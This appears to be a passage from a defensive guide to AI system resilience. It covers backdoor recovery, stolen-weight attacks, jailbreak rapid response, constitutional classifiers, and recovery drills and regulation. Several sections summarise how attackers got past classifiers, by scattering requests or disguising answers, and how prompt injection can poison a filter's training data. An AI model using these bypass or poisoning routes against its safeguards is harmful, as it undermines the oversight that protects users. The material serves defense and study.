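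The owner also has to consider what waiting costs. In the earlier example, the bank's model caught 90% of fraud and its rules caught 70%. If criminals attempt £100,000 of fraud a day, relying on the rules for another week while engineers retrain the model costs £140,000 in extra fraud. Suppose an unlearned model is ready now, with a 20% chance that the backdoor still works, and an attacker could take £1 million through it before anyone noticed. The expected loss is £200,000, so the bank should wait. If the bank has a person review every payment above £1,000, and this cuts the possible loss to £200,000, the expected loss falls to £40,000 and the bank should use the unlearned model for that week. The 20% is a guess that nobody can reliably check, but the bank can enforce the £1,000 limit even if the guess is wrong.

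## Adapting defenses when the weakness cannot be removed

Rolling a model back removes a backdoor an attacker added, but it also brings back every weakness the earlier version had. If someone finds a new jailbreak for a chat assistant and the owner restores last month's weights, the jailbreak will probably still work, because it exploits something the model learned long before. If attackers steal the weights, the owner can rebuild every server and restore the model, but the thieves can still use their copy to develop attacks against the restored one. In both cases the owner has to change the defenses around the weakness, and keep changing them as attackers adapt.

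### Recovering after weight theft

Replacing a stolen model with a newly trained one gives little protection, because attacks transfer between models that do the same job. In *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022), attacks computed on stolen image classifiers succeeded 97.2% of the time against those classifiers and 86.6% of the time against replacements trained to be slightly different.

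The recovery system Neo looks for a trace that these attacks leave. An attacker adjusts a picture until it fools the stolen model, so the picture fits that model very closely and usually fools the replacement less convincingly, if at all.

1. The owner trains a new version on the original data plus unrelated, computer-generated pictures, with a different kind of picture added to each label. Each version gets its own secret selection, which changes how it responds to unusual inputs.
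2. The stolen version stops answering users, but the owner keeps it for comparison.
3. When a picture arrives, the new version chooses a label $y$, and a filter checks whether any stolen version fits that label suspiciously better.

After $i$ thefts, the filter calculates

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{j \le i}\bigl[\ell(F_{i+1}(x), y) - \ell(F_j(x), y)\bigr]$$

where $F_{i+1}$ is the new version, $F_1$ to $F_i$ are the stolen ones, and the loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a version gives to $y$. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cancerous mole. The stolen model gives it a 99.9% probability of being harmless and the new version gives it 40%, so the difference is about 0.92. For an ordinary picture that the two versions rate at 95% and 93%, the difference is only 0.02. The owner sets the threshold by running ordinary pictures through the filter.

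After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on each of four tasks, including face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis, while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary pictures. The hidden training data reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Repeated thefts weaken the method, because an attacker with several versions can design a picture that doesn't fit any one of them too closely. When the attacker had seven stolen versions, the filter caught 81% of attacks on one task. Shan and colleagues counted a model as recovered if attacks succeeded no more than 20% of the time. Neo recovered from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 thefts, depending on the task and the attack, while other defenses adapted for the purpose recovered from fewer than two. The team also tried seven attacks designed to get around Neo, none of which lowered the average by more than 1.7 thefts.

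Counting a 20% attack success rate as recovery is generous unless the owner also limits how often an attacker can try. Because of false alarms, a clinic that checks 1,000 pictures a day would also have to review about 50 harmless ones by hand. With no false alarms allowed, Neo recovered from about four thefts.

The method also assumes that the owner notices the theft and has kept the training data somewhere the attacker didn't reach. It assumes that the attacker has only a little of that data and can't easily get a very similar model elsewhere. A firm that built its classifier from a freely downloadable model may not meet that last condition. Each filter also contains all the earlier stolen versions, so a new attacker who breaks in gets them all.

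Shan and colleagues tested only image classifiers. It isn't obvious how to apply their comparison to a language model, which can word a harmful answer in many ways instead of choosing one label. The language-model defenses described below learn from attacks that somebody has seen or anticipated, whereas Neo can recognize an unfamiliar attack because the owner knows which copy the attacker used. Neither approach can stop a thief from running a stolen language model.

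### Rapid response to a new jailbreak

Attackers have broken some of the best language-model defenses within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one and its variants soon after it appears.

The method starts with a single successful attack. A language model summarizes the attack's strategy and writes similar attacks that ask for other harmful things, in up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The developer then trains a filter on these variants and an equal number of harmless messages. The filter reads each message before the main model, which stays the same.

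Peng and colleagues tested five ways of using the variants against six kinds of jailbreak, with three main models. Retraining the filter worked best. After the filter had seen one example of each kind of attack, the average success rate of further attacks of those kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the attacks, which the filter hadn't seen, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. At those rates, an attack that used to work 48% of the time would work 0.2% of the time unaltered and 3.2% of the time altered. Much of the improvement came from the variants. A filter trained only on the original examples let through 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% when it was also trained on the variants.

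The "unfamiliar" attacks were modifications of the same six strategies, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't measure how well the filter would work against a new strategy.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless messages. Peng and colleagues call the increase minimal for the retrained filter, but they plot it without stating a number. They also acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly because its harmless training messages came from the same public collection as the test messages. A company whose customers write about different subjects could see more wrong refusals.

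Rapid response can't help the people harmed before the developer notices an attack. If a jailbreak produces 50 harmful answers an hour, and the developer takes six hours to notice it and two to update the filter, attackers get 400 harmful answers. That might be tolerable for insults but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, where a single complete answer may be too many. Developers can hear about jailbreaks earlier by paying people to report them. Anthropic runs a standing reward program for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on almost any request, and wants the program to be the central place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

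### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A developer can also train a filter before anyone has seen a particular attack. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples for each subject, and software translates, rewords and disguises them. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. If a new danger appears, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

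Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers. About 183 took an active part, and none found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the unprotected model. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. These results come from different systems, so they don't show that the practical version would have withstood the same testing. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

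The contest also exposed an ordinary programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. An owner who adds an adaptive filter therefore still has to test the software that acts on the filter's decisions.

Further testing found two general ways around the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation. This took more computing power, so they added a first check that needs less computing and sends only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the protected model's internal activity.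 The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining a classifier with the probe helped more than adding another classifier.

A serious vulnerability in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Classifier computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
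|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reply read with the conversation | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing power is large and easy to measure. The improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, there would be about a 15% chance of results this lopsided, even treating every attempt as independent. The bounty rules and the questions also changed during the project. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the version that first runs a classifier that needs little computing power, but experts outside the program did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

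The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers judged real traffic without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the 0.073% for their rebuilt version of that design is probably a fairer comparison. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged could be lower.

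Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, an example of adapting a defense after a jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique that led to the government's order "in over 99% of cases". That would be a large improvement, but the figure covers only that technique.

### The R²AI proposal

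Rapid response and constitutional classifiers both depend on people to decide when a defense needs to change. The position paper *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for making adaptation a permanent part of the system. The name stands for "resistant and resilient AI". Resistance means withstanding known threats, and resilience means recovering from unforeseen ones and adapting to them. The paper compares this adaptation to the way an immune system learns from exposure to disease.

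In the proposed design, a fast model screens inputs and outputs for known dangers and passes difficult cases to a slower model that reasons about them. A "safety wind tunnel" contains an automated attacker and a verifier that judges whether each attack succeeded. The fast and slow models both learn from the results, and new attacks seen in real use help train the automated attacker.

Sun and colleagues support the proposal with an argument by induction. Let $A_t$ be the system after update $t$, and let $M$ be the set of systems that meet an agreed definition of safety. They assume that

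$$A_{t_0} \in M \quad\text{and}\quad A_t \in M \Rightarrow A_{t+1} \in M$$

A system that starts safe will stay safe forever if every update keeps it safe, but an owner has no obvious way to establish that every update to an opaque model will do so. If each weekly update to a safe system has a 99% chance of keeping it safe, the chance that all 52 updates in a year do so is only 59%.

The experiments with KataGo are also discouraging, because new attackers still beat the final defender after nine rounds of training attackers and defenders against each other. The proposal does include a "reset-and-recover" step for when the system leaves the safe set. The owner halts the system, revises the definition of safety and rebuilds a verified version from parts that are still trusted. This is a sensible recovery plan, but it can begin only after someone or some system detects the problem.

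Leaving a defense unchanged is also risky. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an existing filter, LlamaGuard, blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks when their type was missing from its training. *AdaptiveGuard*'s own filter flags unfamiliar inputs and learns from them, and it blocked all the attacks in a new group after a median of two updates. Sun and colleagues therefore have a good case for adapting defenses often, but a much weaker case for trusting each update because the previous version was safe.

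### Automatic updates as a way in

A defense that learns from attacks has to process material written by attackers, who can use it to corrupt what the defense learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can use prompt injection to get poisoned examples into rapid response's training data. These examples can make the filter block harmless messages with a chosen feature or let through jailbreaks that contain a trigger. The paper reports that Anthropic's safeguards are among the production systems that use rapid response.

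Outsiders can influence some designs in other ways. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that searches weekly or monthly for public collections of jailbreaks, chooses among them partly by popularity, and adds their contents to its knowledge bases without human intervention. Anyone can publish such a collection, and an attacker may be able to inflate its popularity.

Frequent updates also make earlier test results stale, as they do for any self-changing system.

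### Safeguards for a filter that adapts

These dangers are a reason to control how updates reach the live system. The evidence for the available safeguards is uneven.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Update a separate filter and leave the main model alone | A bad update can't change the model's weights, and the owner can quickly restore the old filter | The best results from Peng and colleagues came from retraining only the filter |
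| Confirm a new threat before starting an update | Outsiders can't start updates whenever they like | A filter in production has been through six rounds of updates that each began this way |
| Get harmless examples from a source that outsiders can't write to | Attackers can't pass off harmful messages as harmless ones | Sharma and colleagues used contractors instead of customer conversations |
| Give the model that writes variants no tools, and check its output separately | A planted instruction can do less damage | Similar separation limits prompt injection in agents, but a poisoned variant could still pass the check |
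| Try the new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything | The owner can see a rise in refusals before customers do | Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month |

The production filter in the second row comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). Protecting the harmless examples isn't enough, because the attack Huang and colleagues describe alters only the jailbreak examples. Confirming the threat isn't enough either, because a real jailbreak can also carry an instruction for the model that writes the variants.

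A poisoned update can also leave the total refusal rate almost unchanged. Suppose an attacker teaches the filter to block every message that mentions a particular medicine, which appears in one message in 10,000. The refusal rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points. A random sample of 5,000 conversations, the number Sharma and colleagues used to measure refusals, would have a 61% chance of not mentioning the medicine at all. The owner should therefore compare refusals by subject, and write test messages for subjects that an attacker might want to block.

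A month of shadow deployment is also too slow for an emergency. The owner can instead start using the new filter immediately, keep the old one running, and block any message that either one flags. A poisoned update then can't let through anything the old filter would have stopped, even if the attacker has hidden the trigger well. The update could still make the new filter block harmless messages, but customers will complain about those, and the owner can switch the new filter off without losing the old protection. If each filter refuses 0.05% of traffic, the two together refuse at most 0.1%. Running both takes more computing power, so the emergency filter should have an expiry date, and the owner should fully test or replace it by then.

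## Rehearsing recovery and judging claims of resilience

An emergency filter, a saved model or a fallback is only useful if people can put it into service during an attack. A recovery exercise shows whether they can. It starts from the premise that an attack has succeeded, then measures how long staff take to notice the problem, find a way to keep the service going and repair the system.

The simplest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident. They may discover that nobody on duty has the authority to turn the model off, or that two teams each expect the other to call the provider. They can't learn how long a restoration takes, because the exercise doesn't involve performing one.

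### Planning the exercise

UK financial firms must prepare for "severe but plausible" scenarios, and that standard is a useful guide for any owner of an AI system. If a bank discovers false training data on a Tuesday morning, within an hour of its arrival, and still has a clean copy from the night before, the scenario is plausible but not severe. In a better scenario, a data supplier has been sending false records for three weeks and the bank finds out on a Friday evening. Penetration tests are a good source of scenarios because the testers have already shown that the attacks are feasible.

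A small control team then plants a harmless compromise in a copy of the system without telling the responders. For the bank's fraud model, the team trains a copy on past payments with false labels, so that it misses much more fraud. The copy classifies a replay of old payments, and its decisions never reach a customer's account. The bank already knows which of these payments were fraudulent, so it can calculate what each day's delay would have cost. The team also sends in invented complaints on the days when real customers would have complained.

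Other systems need a different simulated compromise. For an assistant with memory, the team could add a note to a copy's memory saying that alerts from a certain nonexistent machine are routine, then let the copy write further notes based on it. If the system uses a rented model, its owner can't alter the model's weights but can put a small program between the application and the provider to change some answers or block them all.

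The control team keeps a list of everything it plants so that it can clean up more easily and count the false notes or records the investigators missed. Nobody can know that number for certain after a real attack. The corrupted copy has to stay where the release process can't reach it. The team also needs an agreed phrase for stopping the exercise, in case a real attack begins and the responders mistake it for part of the drill.

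Timing starts when the corrupted copy starts running, even though the responders don't yet know about it. The team records when they notice the fault, switch to the fallback, restore the saved files, establish that the restored version is clean, and return it to service. The owner sets a target for each step beforehand.

### An exercise that misses its tolerance

As in the earlier example, suppose the bank's model normally catches 90% of fraud, its fixed rules catch 70%, and the bank can bear a loss of 200 percentage-point-days. The corrupted copy catches 50%.

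| Step | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model is failing | 3 days after the harm begins | 2 days |
| Switch to the fixed rules | 1 hour after noticing | 40 minutes |
| Restore the saved weights | 8 hours after the switch | 3 hours |
| Establish that the restored version is clean | 3 days after the switch | 9 days |
| Return the model to full service | 4 days after the switch | 10 days |

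The bank met its first three targets easily. It lost 40 points a day for two days and 20 points a day for the ten days on rules, about 280 in all. It used up its tolerance six days after the switch to rules, although the model's files had been back on the server since the first afternoon. The bank could truthfully report that it had restored the model in three hours, but that would mislead readers about how well it had recovered.

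"Clean" here means the bank's records show that this version was never trained on the false data. The investigators took five days to find the first false record because nobody had dated the supplier's deliveries. They then spent two days working out which saved versions predated that record, and another two running saved attacks against the version they chose.

The breakdown also shows that restoring the files faster would gain almost nothing. If the bank had dated each delivery, and so found the first false record in one day instead of five, it would have relied on rules for six days instead of ten and the total loss would have been about 200 points. Rules that caught 78% of fraud would have helped as much, because the loss over ten days on rules would have been 120 points instead of 200, which also brings the total to about 200.

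One exercise is a single observation, and staff who know one is due may watch more closely than usual. A bank that meets its detection target in five exercises out of five could still miss that target up to 45% of the time, by the arithmetic used earlier for failed attacks. An owner can't run 300 exercises, but can repeat the shorter parts, such as detection, much more often than the whole sequence.

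### Experiments that measure resilience

*Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) divides attempts to measure resilience into two groups. In the first, experts score how well a system could discover an attack, locate the damage and reconfigure itself. In the second, researchers attack a system, or a realistic model of it, while it does a representative job, and record how well it performs. A recovery exercise is a small experiment of this second type.

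*To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott and Linkov, 2021) takes its procedure from materials testing, in which engineers put a part under increasing load. The researchers first define the system's job and the functions it can't do without. They then apply an attack, vary its strength and record performance throughout. Kott and Linkov admit that how to measure the strength of a cyberattack is still unresolved. The severity of a fault planted in a model can be measured at least roughly. The bank's control team could prepare copies of the model that catch 85%, 75% and 50% of fraud, and find the smallest drop that anyone notices.

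Kott also took part in an experiment on a simulated military vehicle, described in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023). The researchers connected a Toyota security testbed, which contains working vehicle control units, to a vehicle simulated in a game engine. Simulated malware stopped the controller for the engine's cooling fan from switching the fan off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, so the vehicle lost roughly a quarter of its available torque. A defensive program monitored the engine temperature, waited to confirm that the fault was persistent, then reinstalled the controller's software, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds.

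The attacks began 283 seconds into one run and 619 seconds into another. Over the period when the attacked vehicle's fuel efficiency differed from normal, it was 10.76% lower in the first run and 11.42% lower in the second. Ellis and colleagues also fitted the results to an equation for functionality $F$, the vehicle's performance as a share of normal:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (F_N - F)\,B(t) - F\,M(t)$$

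Here $F_N$ is normal functionality, $M$ is the strength of the malware while it acts, and $B$ is the strength of the defenses once recovery begins. If $B$ is 0.1 per minute, the system regains half of its lost performance in about seven minutes. Engineers could use the fitted values to compare designs, although two runs are too few to show how much the values vary.

For a system with several goals, Ellis and colleagues square the score for each goal, add the squares and take the square root. This can give a bad system too high a score. Suppose a fraud model blocks every payment, so it scores 1 for catching fraud and 0 for letting honest customers pay. With equal weights, its normalized score is $\sqrt{(1^2+0^2)/2} \approx 0.71$, compared with 0.5 for a simple average. An owner should look at the score for each goal before combining them.

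Cadet and colleagues simulated a network closer to an ordinary office's. An attacker tried to reach three critical servers while one of five automated defenders responded. The researchers counted how often the attacker disrupted those servers and averaged the count over 100 games.

| Defender | Disruptions per game |
|---|---|
| Watches but takes no action | 964 |
| Restores some suspicious machines, following fixed rules | 837 |
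| Learned policy | 99 |
| Learned policy that has to respond to any sign of compromise | 29 |
| The same, and also sets up decoys | 2 |

The ranking stayed the same across five network layouts. In 16% of the attacks on one layout, however, the damage to the ordinary learned policy's network peaked at about twice the overall average. A report on a series of exercises should therefore include the worst result as well as the mean.

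These experiments don't measure how quickly anyone could recover from an attack on a model's behavior. Ellis and colleagues could reinstall known-good software, and Cadet and colleagues let the defender return a machine to an earlier clean state for a small fixed penalty. The owner of a poisoned model may have no version known to be clean, and finding one took most of the time in the bank's exercise. Three of the five defenders were learned policies, but the attacker followed a fixed strategy and attacked only the servers. It never tried to poison or mislead the defender, as the opponents trained against KataGo did.

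The choice of what to record also matters more for a model. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) describes an attack that halved a system's technical performance without much effect on its mission, measured by results such as the number of flights flown. By contrast, a backdoor can let the attacker's payments through while every ordinary measure stays at its normal level. If the bank plants a backdoor in an exercise, it has to measure performance separately on payments that contain the trigger, or the attack will not appear on the curve. With that change, the procedure transfers well, since it requires only a defined job, a known attack and a record of performance.

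### What laws and standards require

Several documents offer system owners an outside standard for recovery, but only some impose duties, and none sets a time limit for proving a model clean.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to Shelby, the EU agreed in May 2026 to defer the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Shelby described the deal as provisional, but it has since become law. Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud, so Article 15 would probably apply to a bank's credit model but not its fraud model.

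The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Shelby points out that the act treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other information technology, so the firm's duties to manage risk, test and report incidents cover the model too.

ETSI, one of Europe's standards bodies, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a European standard in December 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish their own versions. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Such standards are normally voluntary, so even the "shall" requirements bind only organizations that claim to follow the standard or must follow it under a contract or another rule.

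NIST is drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on January 30, 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that NIST has since renamed it the Cyber SI Profile because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". In November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments", with no final version. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* calls the draft nonbinding but suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may eventually use it to judge whether an organization took reasonable care.

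The Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury published a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience on May 15, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). The statement brings together existing messages and isn't meant to introduce new expectations, according to a footnote on the FCA's page.

| Document | Status in November 2026 | Duties relevant to recovery | Advice or options |
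|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but the high-risk duties don't apply yet | Resist attacks; where appropriate, detect, respond to and resolve poisoning; control feedback loops | Backup or fail-safe plans |
| DORA | Law, in application | Test response and recovery plans every year; selected firms also undergo threat-led tests | No method specific to models |
| ETSI baseline | Voluntary standard | For those who follow it: create, test and maintain a recovery plan for the AI system | Make sure a known good state can be restored; retest after major updates |
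| NIST profile | Draft | None | All of it |
| UK joint statement | Published | None beyond existing rules | Recover quickly; consider automated defenses |

Article 15, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, gives providers a lot of discretion over resilience. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup plans. The duty on feedback loops is firmer. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that its biased outputs will become its own training data. For example, if a bank rejects applicants from one town and then trains its credit model on those rejections as though they were defaults, the model will rate people from that town as more and more likely to default. An attacker could start such a loop with a few false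 records, but the duty applies even without an attack.

Threat-led penetration testing, under Article 26 of DORA, is much more demanding than an ordinary test because the testers find out which real attackers are likely to target the firm and imitate their methods on the live systems behind its critical services. Firms that the authorities select must do this at least every three years. The test is good evidence of how well a firm detects and responds to a break-in, and the firm can include a model among the targets. But a bank that retrains its model weekly will use about 150 versions between tests, and testers should not poison the live model to see how long the repair takes. The exercise described above fits better in the yearly test of recovery plans under Article 11, which also requires a new test after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions.

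ETSI's standard is the most specific of the five about AI, and it calls for much of what recovery depends on, including logs, records of where training data came from and published hashes of model files. However, it requires an organization to test its recovery plan but only recommends making sure that it can restore a known good state. Read literally, an organization could meet the testing requirement even if the test showed that no clean version existed.

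The UK statement deals mainly with attackers who use AI, and hardly at all with attacks on a firm's own models. The FCA and the other authorities judge that current models can already outperform a skilled practitioner at cyberattacks, faster and at lower cost. For recovery, they refer firms to practices published in October 2025. A UK bank's actual duty comes from the older rules on impact tolerances, which have applied in full since 2025 and cover AI like any other resource an important service depends on.

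MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to update its incident response guidance, Special Publication 800-61, for AI, and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse and malfunction. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop report in November. Until NIST publishes the update, US organizations have no final NIST guidance specifically on recovering an AI system after an attack.

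### Questions for an assessor

An assessor might be an auditor, a board member or a customer deciding whether to rely on the system. Evidence of compliance with any of these documents is only part of what the assessor needs, and owners often use accurate evidence to answer an easier question than the assessor's.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner restore the model? | A timed restoration, with a matching hash and normal results on known cases | A backup that nobody has ever restored |
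| How does the owner know that the restored version is clean? | Records of the data each version learned from, and an exercise in which investigators found planted records | A file date from before the alarm |
| Do the test results apply to the system in use? | Hashes of the current weights, instructions, memory and tools that match the test report | A good report on a retired version with the same product name |
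| Would anyone notice a model that still answers but answers wrongly? | Detection times for planted faults of several sizes, including the faults nobody caught | A record of 99.9% uptime |
| Can the service run without the model for as long as a repair takes? | Backlogs and error rates from shifts worked without it | A plan that names "human oversight" as the fallback |
| Does the defense work against attackers who study it? | Results from testers who knew the defense, with their budget and the number of distinct ideas they tried | A high block rate on a public list of attacks |
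| Can the owner undo an agent's actions? | A trial reversal for each type of action, and an approval step for those that nobody can reverse | The agent's own assurance that it can roll back |
| What if the provider withdraws the model? | A day's real work done on the substitute | A signed contract with a second provider |
| What remains untested? | A list of untried attacks, and a named person who has accepted the risk | A certificate |

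A system owner who rents a model can't supply some of this evidence, such as a hash of the weights. The owner can instead supply the provider's version name and dated records of the model's results on known cases, but these are weaker evidence. The assessor should record which conclusions depend on the provider's word.

The assessor should also choose what to check, because an owner who picks the backup will naturally pick one that works. The assessor could name a date from the past year, ask the staff to restore the version in use that day, and have them show from their records what data it was trained on. It is also worth asking for reports of failed exercises. If the bank can show its ten-day result, the change it made to the supplier's records, and a later exercise that stayed within the tolerance, it has better evidence of resilience than a firm whose exercises have all gone smoothly.
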